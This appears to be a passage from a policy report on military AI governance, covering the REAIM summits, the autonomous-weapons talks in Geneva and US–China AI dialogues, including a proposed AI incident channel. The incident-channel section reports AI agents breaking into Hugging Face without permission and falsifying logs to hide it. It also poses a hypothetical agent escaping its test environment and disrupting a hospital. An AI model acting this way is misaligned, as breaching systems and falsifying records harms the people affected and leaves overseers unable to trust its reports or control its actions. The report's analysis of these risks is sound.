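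Spain held the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document at the summit. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
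| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| India | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The third document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is the most practical of the three. It recommends that armies keep audit trails, report incidents, review AI weapons for legality and train operators before a system enters service. It also suggests that governments consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, so that a malfunction does not start a fight. This would be a useful confidence-building measure between enemies, but in few cases did both sides sign. Pakistan signed without India, and Ukraine without Russia. Greece and Türkiye, which are both in NATO and have often come close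 to fighting each other, are an exception.

The 2026 text drops the nuclear passage, but that did not bring China back. Eight of NATO's 32 members are also missing from the Spanish list, including Poland and the three Baltic states, which have more reason than most to fear a Russian attack. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back while Russia and China moved fast.

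### The American declaration of 2023

At the summit in The Hague, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text with other governments and reissued it that November. Hoekstra welcomed the declaration as a response to the Call to Action, but it is more specific than the Call.

Governments that endorse the declaration say their armed forces should adopt ten measures. They should review new systems for legality, and senior officials should oversee any use with serious consequences, such as in weapons. Each system should have a defined purpose and be tested for it throughout its life. Operators should understand a system's limits so that they don't trust it blindly. Armed forces should also be able to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon,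 and nobody checks whether its signatories comply. The first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version left that out.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American declaration. Most were American allies, though not all were democracies. The signatories met in March 2024 and set up three working groups, and Bahrain, a monarchy, agreed to help lead the one on testing. This went beyond endorsement, since officials from different armies were to compare how they check their systems.

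China, Russia and India have not joined the declaration, although the United States invited every country. China recommended working through the United Nations instead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Russia also prefers the United Nations, and in 2023 it was very unlikely to sign an American text on responsible warfare. China and Russia could have met most of the ten measures on paper. But signing would have gained them little and lost them some prestige, because they would have accepted the United States as the author of the rules, many of which resembled existing Pentagon policies.

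### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers to its target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

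The software that Israel and the United States have used to propose targets in Gaza and Iran would mostly fall outside this definition too, because people are supposed to approve the strikes. The REAIM summits cannot make law, but their texts cover such software, so their scope is broader than that of the Geneva talks.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 with 128 parties. Each protocol to the treaty deals with one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or lasers designed to blind soldiers. A new protocol would have to pass through several stages:

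1. The parties adopt an agenda and settle who may speak.
2. They give a group of government experts a mandate, which says what the group is to write and by when.
3. The experts agree on a draft.
4. The parties adopt it as a protocol.
5. Each government decides whether to join. The protocol takes effect six months after 20 have done so, and binds only those that have joined.

By custom, the parties take the first four decisions by consensus. The chair reads out a proposal, and it passes if nobody objects. If one delegation objects, however weak its reasons, the others cannot outvote it and have to change the wording or give up. Often a government does not need to object, because the others have already weakened the text to avoid a refusal.

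When the parties met for their review conference on 16 November 2026, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, including humanitarian organisations, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the chair had to adjourn, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

Russia could let a protocol pass and then decline to join it at the fifth stage, but the protocol would still give other governments a standard by which to condemn Russian weapons, and might discourage them from buying any. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough.

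### The review conference of November 2026

The conference had a better starting point than earlier ones. In September, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had put the outcome of the last expert session in doubt. The experts still reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol at the end of the year (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026)).

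They did not get it. After arguing through the night, the parties agreed on 21 November to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the instrument could still become legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

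This result is a little better than the one in 2021, when the previous review conference gave the experts ten days to consider "possible measures". The parties now agree that they are writing a text. But Russia can still refuse the draft in 2028, as it refused the agenda in 2026.

Resolutions in the UN General Assembly need only a majority, and recent ones on autonomous weapons have had wide support. The Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state sits, has voted on the subject each autumn. In 2024 it approved a resolution calling for consultations in New York by 161 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, with the United States and Israel joining the three opponents and China abstaining. In October 2026, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, as the International Committee of the Red Cross reminded delegates in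 Geneva, but a month later those states could not get a firm negotiating mandate past the objectors. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, which also makes them easy to support.

### Are autocracies the obstacle?

Russia was the main obstacle in the 2026 talks. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. China and Iran, also autocracies, were among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were open to one.

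The limits China supports on autonomous weapons are narrower than they first appear. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries in favour of new law, but "on use only", so it would have remained free to develop and build the weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five criteria: it is lethal, acts without any human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

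A swarm of drones that hunts enemy vehicles for an hour without supervision does not meet the third test if its commander can recall it, so China would count it as acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon that met every test, since it might attack their own troops, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore accept a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to want.

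Several democracies have refused binding rules more openly. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the failure in 2021, and all but Russia are democracies by the usual test of free elections. Their reasons differ. The United States thinks each country should control its own weapons in line with humanitarian law, and in 2026 it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. It told the conference that Trump and Xi had just discussed human control of such weapons, but it would not commit to a treaty.

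India voted against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, arguing that it would duplicate the work in Geneva. It has also called a binding instrument premature and warned against stigmatising a technology. The argument about duplication is less convincing because India had helped to stop the Geneva talks from producing a treaty two years earlier. India has also fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and this may matter more than its concern about duplication.

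Britain did not back the Irish proposal. Antena 3 lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany among the governments that wanted a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had supported the Irish call for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been willing to negotiate a protocol while preferring a non-binding agreement, so it is hard to count them on either side.

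The 40 supporters of new law in 2021 included Algeria, Cuba, Egypt and Kazakhstan, none of which lets its people vote out the government. Whether a state makes advanced weapons or expects to need them soon seems to predict its position better than regime type does. This explains why the United States and Russia ended up on the same side despite their quarrels, and why South Korea, which faces a much larger North Korean army, is reluctant. It also makes the other countries' support less impressive, because a country with no autonomous weapons programme gives up nothing by calling for a ban. Ukraine is an exception. It relies heavily on drones to defend itself, yet Antena 3 includes it among the countries open to a protocol.

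### The landmine treaty as a model

Supporters of a ban can leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty among themselves, without other governments' consent. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021, citing the treaty against antipersonnel landmines. In 1996 the parties to the same weapons convention restricted mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited every government that wanted a complete ban to sign one, and 122 did so in Ottawa in December 1997.

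The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, but it still achieved a lot. Its members, eventually more than 160, destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in the weapon almost ended, and the number of people killed or injured by mines fell steeply over the next fifteen years. Even the United States largely stopped using antipersonnel mines.

This restraint weakened when governments felt threatened. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. Of those five, only Finland is on the list from A Coruña.

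Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way. Rich armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but many of them now expect autonomy to decide battles, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Autonomous weapons are also harder to recognise than mines, because two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of software that makes one of them wait for a person's approval. An army could change that line overnight, and inspectors would struggle to detect the change. In the repeated game described at the start, states find it harder to keep an agreement when breaches stay hidden.

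By April 2023, the Dutch foreign ministry thought that binding agreements on military AI made sense only if enough countries supported them, according to its internal note *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023). The note does not specify how many countries would be enough, or whether they would have to include the United States, Russia and China.

The argument for staying in Geneva is that the main makers of these weapons take part in the talks there, and a protocol they accepted would restrain the arsenals that matter most. This has worked once, in 1995, when the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them on a large scale. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined that ban. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to agree, because those governments want them and had little interest in blinding lasers.

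Weak wording has not reliably kept the major powers involved either. None of the three REAIM texts was binding, yet China endorsed only one and the United States only two. Governments that weaken a text to please a rival should therefore ask for something in return, such as a promise to share test methods or report accidents.

A treaty without the main powers would probably do the most good by reducing sales of autonomous weapons. Many countries will buy these weapons rather than design them, and a ban could shrink that market, as the landmine treaty did for mines. Fewer sales would also mean fewer weapons for armed groups to steal. The treaty would do little to protect soldiers in a war between Russia and Ukraine, or between China and the United States.

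Supporters of a weapons treaty could keep negotiating in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a separate text. That might put some pressure on Russia, whose veto would matter less if the other states were clearly ready to leave. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

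## Official talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Direct talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree, unlike the weapons talks in Geneva. Their officials have met specifically to discuss AI at least twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at several summits.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The talks took place on 14 May 2024 and had three chairs, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published in English. The chairs were Yang Tao, who ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology;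 and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council.

China had therefore put a specialist on the United States in charge, while the Americans had sent specialists on technology. Officials from China's science and industry ministries, planning agency and internet regulator played supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

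The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over the restrictions, the subject China cared about most. Geopolitechs found very limited consensus in the Chinese account and no concrete result.

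A second round seemed likely that summer. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing at the end of August. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) pointed out that the Chinese press release indicated the AI talks would resume. They did not resume before Biden left office in January 2025.

Neither government has fully explained the delay. The American election was ten weeks away when Wang and Sullivan met, and Chinese diplomats had little reason to settle technical questions with officials who might soon leave office. Delay was probably also easier because the Geneva talks relied on diplomats. They could restate their positions but were poorly placed to compare ways of testing a model, so neither side lost much by waiting. Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day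 in office and spent much of 2025 in a tariff war with China.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's account included the same point. The two presidents also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

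This was new for China. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and American officials later urged China and Russia to do the same, but China did not. Before the California summit of 2023, newspapers predicted a joint pledge on AI and nuclear command, but the presidents agreed only to talk. As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar passage.

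Beijing probably changed its position because the promise required it to give up very little. Xi already chairs the central commission that controls China's nuclear forces, and he is unlikely to give a computer authority that he guards so closely. Scholars and retired officers from the two countries had also discussed the idea unofficially for several years. In Lima, China could give the departing U.S. president a modest success without accepting inspections.

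The Lima statement is narrower than the American policy of 2022, which required human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The two leaders mentioned only the decision, which leaves out the satellites, radars and software used to detect incoming missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had reported the attack as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision but might have made a terrible one. The omission matters more now because the Pentagon believes that China is building the means to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land.

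Targeting is also missing. AI that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers does not decide whether to fire. But if it works well, the country that owns the launchers may fear losing them in a first strike, which gives it a reason to fire early.

Nobody can check the promise either, because nuclear command systems are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. Even a full inspection might not show whether humans are really in control. An officer who has four minutes to approve a computer's advice, and has always approved it in exercises, is formally in control but may in practice just be following the computer.

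An essay published by CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, gives some idea of what Chinese experts might accept next. It rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic, suggests that AI could bring benefits there, and proposes that the two countries identify red lines both can accept. This is a scholar's view, not the government's, but it is more practical than a general promise of human control because the two sides would have to discuss particular uses.

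### Bessent's protocol, May 2026

The two countries' presidents announced nothing further on AI for eighteen months. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

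Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, he said the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI" together, a much broader purpose than keeping AI models from terrorists.

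Bessent's starting point was sensible because terrorists threaten both governments, and neither has to limit its own power to stop them. Another essay from Tsinghua CISS calls misuse by such groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biology.

But such a protocol would affect the two countries differently. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse a suspicious customer. Many of China's best models are free to download, so their developers can't screen who uses them. To achieve what Bessent described, Beijing would have to ask its companies to hold back their most dangerous models, or at least to test them thoroughly before release. Neither government has published a protocol.

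Specialists disagreed about how much the May summit had achieved. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, credited the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Stanford's DigiChina project called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

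Some former American officials argued that talks would be worth having even without an agreement, because the United States would learn about China's advances, risks and weak points (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is useful in Washington because it doesn't depend on trusting China, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

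### Two versions of the September agreement

The next talks took place in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described them in advance as the first on AI under the Trump administration. According to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

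Bessent proposed a system by which each government would alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, and the Chinese side did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). It had accepted by the end of the week. The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

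| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

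The two versions are so close that officials must have drafted them together, which makes this the best-documented AI agreement between the two governments. They differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own.

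Neither government defined what would count as an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what they would tell each other, although some people were already comparing the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The two governments have different hopes for the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the summit, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should be at the centre of global governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). An incident channel can work despite this disagreement, because the two countries can warn each other about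 accidents without agreeing on the role of the United Nations.

The choice of negotiators may matter more. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks. In 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry announced the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations and said that follow-up would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He meet often and have more direct access to their presidents than Yang, Center and Chhabra had. But they are also bargaining over tariffs, soybeans and minerals. The AI dialogue may end if the trade talks collapse, or one side may demand a trade concession to keep it going.

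### What Bessent promised and what he reported

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

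The exchange on testing was the most ambitious part of the speech, because it would bring American and Chinese officials close to the work that the network of safety institutes does without China. But Bessent said only that he expected it, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he also called the presidents' meetings "historic in their frequency". The Shenzhen meeting would be their third of the year, and a fourth would follow in Miami.

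Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways in the interview: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

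A rule about any military decision would seem to forbid guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, but a rule about major operations would not. Many warships carry these guns because a sailor would react too slowly. The United States has used them for decades and is expanding its work on autonomy. In September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). So Bessent almost certainly intended the narrower meaning.

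Even with that meaning, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar observes. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, a general could comply by signing a single order to send out a thousand autonomous drones.

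Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. Enforcing the rule would slow them down, because a person would have to think about each decision.

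The larger problem is that only one government has described the understanding. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. China has called for human control of AI in general since 2023, so Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's report but does not confirm it.

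The leaders could put military matters in writing when they wanted to. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence was easy to agree on because all three countries had endorsed it before. Trump and Xi may have agreed on military AI in conversation, with no time for their officials to draft a text, or China may not have wanted to sign a limit on weapons it is still developing. The Lima sentence on AI and nuclear weapons remains the only specific limit on military AI that both governments have published.

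China confirmed the dialogue Bessent announced in May but described it differently. In September, it confirmed his account of the incident channel almost word for word. Based on this record, he is probably not inventing the Shenzhen understanding, but he may be making it sound more precise than it was.

Trump's position has also moved. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. At a press conference after Shenzhen, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. He also said there that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

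### Whether the November round took place

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they held one. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that they had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the round was still due that month. By early December, no public account of the meeting from either government and no result were known.

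The 27th was a poor date because it was the day after Thanksgiving, when most American officials are on holiday, and tensions over trade had just risen. On the 25th Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on Chinese goods, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. They may also regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

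The governments have also agreed to create the incident channel, but they have not specified an office, a telephone number or an opening date.

### The parts of an incident channel

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

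Existing rules fit this purpose badly. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers a loss of control that injures someone, but perhaps not one that only shuts down a computer system abroad. Chinese rules from the same year give operators of critical networks one hour to report incidents, but they cover attacks on Chinese networks and failures within them, not harm that a Chinese AI agent does in another country.

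The two governments would then need a threshold for deciding which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would catch problems earlier than the one Chan expects, but it would produce more messages. Senior officials would soon stop paying attention to a channel that carried ten trivial warnings a week. But if the channel were used only for disasters, the people at each end would have had no practice with it when the first one happened.

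Such agents already exist. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under Triolo's test, a similar break-in at a Chinese site would call for a warning to Beijing.

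Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. This could be awkward for China, whose association of institutes mainly represents the country abroad and has no authority over companies. China's internet regulator or industry ministry would have more power to get answers from them.

The hardest part of designing the channel is protecting secrets. A warning has to include enough detail for the other country to protect itself, but neither government will want to reveal how a leading model works, which weaknesses it can exploit, or how its intelligence services noticed the incident. Bucknall and colleagues rated shared formats for reporting incidents among the safest things for rivals to work on, but reporting a real incident is riskier than agreeing on a format. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of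 tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Most incidents should stay with the technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should be told quickly. She divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, which need different kinds of messages. After an accident, the country where the AI came from can send a warning. But that country may know nothing about an attack by criminals, so the country under attack has to be able to ask about it.

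### One incident, from a hospital to the hotline

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent accidentally gets out of its test environment. A hospital in a Chinese city then loses its patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

If a hospital's computers failed and Chinese investigators traced the trouble to a data centre in the United States, an accident would at that point look the same as an attack. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, people could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation because major powers trust each other so little.

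Meanwhile, the company's engineers notice that the agent is active where it should not be. They shut it down, save a copy of its records where the agent cannot alter them, and call the responsible office in Washington. The duty officer there asks whether the agent affected another country, whether it could hurt people, and whether any part of it is still running. The answers to the first two questions are enough to meet the threshold.

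The officer then contacts a named counterpart in Beijing. The officer gives the time, the systems affected and the addresses the agent used, says the United States believes it was an accident, and explains what the company has shut down, but leaves out the model's design. It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the flaw that let the agent in. Chinese engineers need to know about it to repair the hospital's system, but American hospitals may use the same software, and a description of the flaw would also show how to attack them. The officer might say which component to disconnect and promise to share the details once both countries have a repair.

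Technical staff in Beijing compare the message with the hospital's records. If the times and addresses match, they tell the investigators and ask for a fuller report later. If a patient has died, or the agent has also reached a power grid or a military network, they call a minister, who may call Xi.

A little arithmetic shows how much such a warning is worth. Suppose Chinese officials think at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe that American officials would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and that after a real attack they would pretend it was an accident 20% of the time. Once a warning arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack is

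0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%.

If no warning arrives, the chance is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

Because the channel exists, Chinese officials have more reason to suspect an attack when Washington sends no warning. This is not a problem if American companies report accidents promptly. But if they were slow or secretive, and Washington could send a warning after only 30% of accidents, a warning would lower the suspicion of an attack only to 40% and silence would raise it only to 53%. Chinese officials would learn very little either way. The channel's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how well American companies report accidents. The agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs, which suggests that even an honest company may not know what to report.

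A hotline also depends on both sides answering it. The two countries' presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. Within hours of the United States shooting down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Calls on a technical channel might be answered more readily, because an engineer's answer carries less political meaning than a minister's. It would also help to agree that every message will get a reply within an hour and to hold a test call every month.

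Politics could stop the warning from being sent at all. If the same accident happened in reverse, with a Chinese agent and an American hospital, Beijing would have to admit that a Chinese company had harmed American patients, at a time when Bessent blames Chinese models for AI attacks in general. It might well stay silent. The two governments could make warnings easier to send by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish one without the other's consent. Warning the other side about a military AI system that went wrong would be harder still, and it is unclear whether a channel set up by trade negotiators would cover such a case.

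### How far the talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. According to VOA, he argues that cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, two states likewise have the strongest reason to race when they are nearly level. McGuire still favours talks because they can help each government understand the risks and can build some confidence.

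Others expect more. Sisson does not foresee a breakthrough but thinks even a modest agreement could lay the groundwork for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Abiri wants the two governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. That would go well beyond exchanging warnings, because it concerns how companies behave even when nothing has gone wrong.

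The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies, though the decline had begun before the deal. The ministers met three times in a little over a year. Under Trump the dialogue met once more in a new form, in October 2017, and then lapsed as the two countries moved towards a trade war. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This narrow channel on a technical subject started quickly and may have done some good, but it did not survive the worsening of relations.

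It would count against McGuire's view if one government reported an embarrassing accident by one of its own companies before the other found out. Such a report would be politically damaging, and a government that saw the incident channel as merely symbolic would not make it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected would also count against McGuire, especially if the two sides applied an agreed method to their own models and compared the results. More summits would not prove him wrong, nor would simply opening the channel, which he already allows for.

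Relations between the United States and China held up in late November despite the new American chip rule. China extended its pause on some mineral export controls until 27 January 2027, and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing aircraft. Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump lobbied for his return. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was "having some patience" but had many options, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The trade truce expires on 10 January, which may provide another test of McGuire's view. If it lapses and officials keep discussing AI anyway, McGuire has probably set the limit too low. If they cancel the AI talks to protest against a tariff, he will look right, and putting trade negotiators in charge of those talks will have been a mistake.

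## Unofficial dialogues and the search for common ground

Between May 2024 and September 2026, the American and Chinese governments held no known official talks devoted to AI, but experts from the two countries kept meeting, though they had no power to commit their governments to anything. Scientists met in Venice, Shanghai and London, and a smaller group of security specialists continued a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had begun in 2019.

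### How an unofficial dialogue runs

Private donors paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names them as the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation, and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest founded. Forrest wants to use AI to spare civilians in war, and he traces the project to a conversation with a senior leader. Brookings says its donors don't influence its work.

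Organisers look for experts whom officials might listen to. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team in early 2025, had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. On the Chinese side, Brookings first approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). More than 20 Chinese experts have contributed, though not all attend every round.

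Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, described its ground rules in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The group published nothing for the first few years, so its members did not have to perform for an audience at home. They met in neutral countries and left time for dinners and private conversations, so they already knew each other when the pandemic forced them online.

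Secrecy also protects governments. R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have "total deniability" about such a group's ideas, which they can adopt or reject. He added that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders for these.

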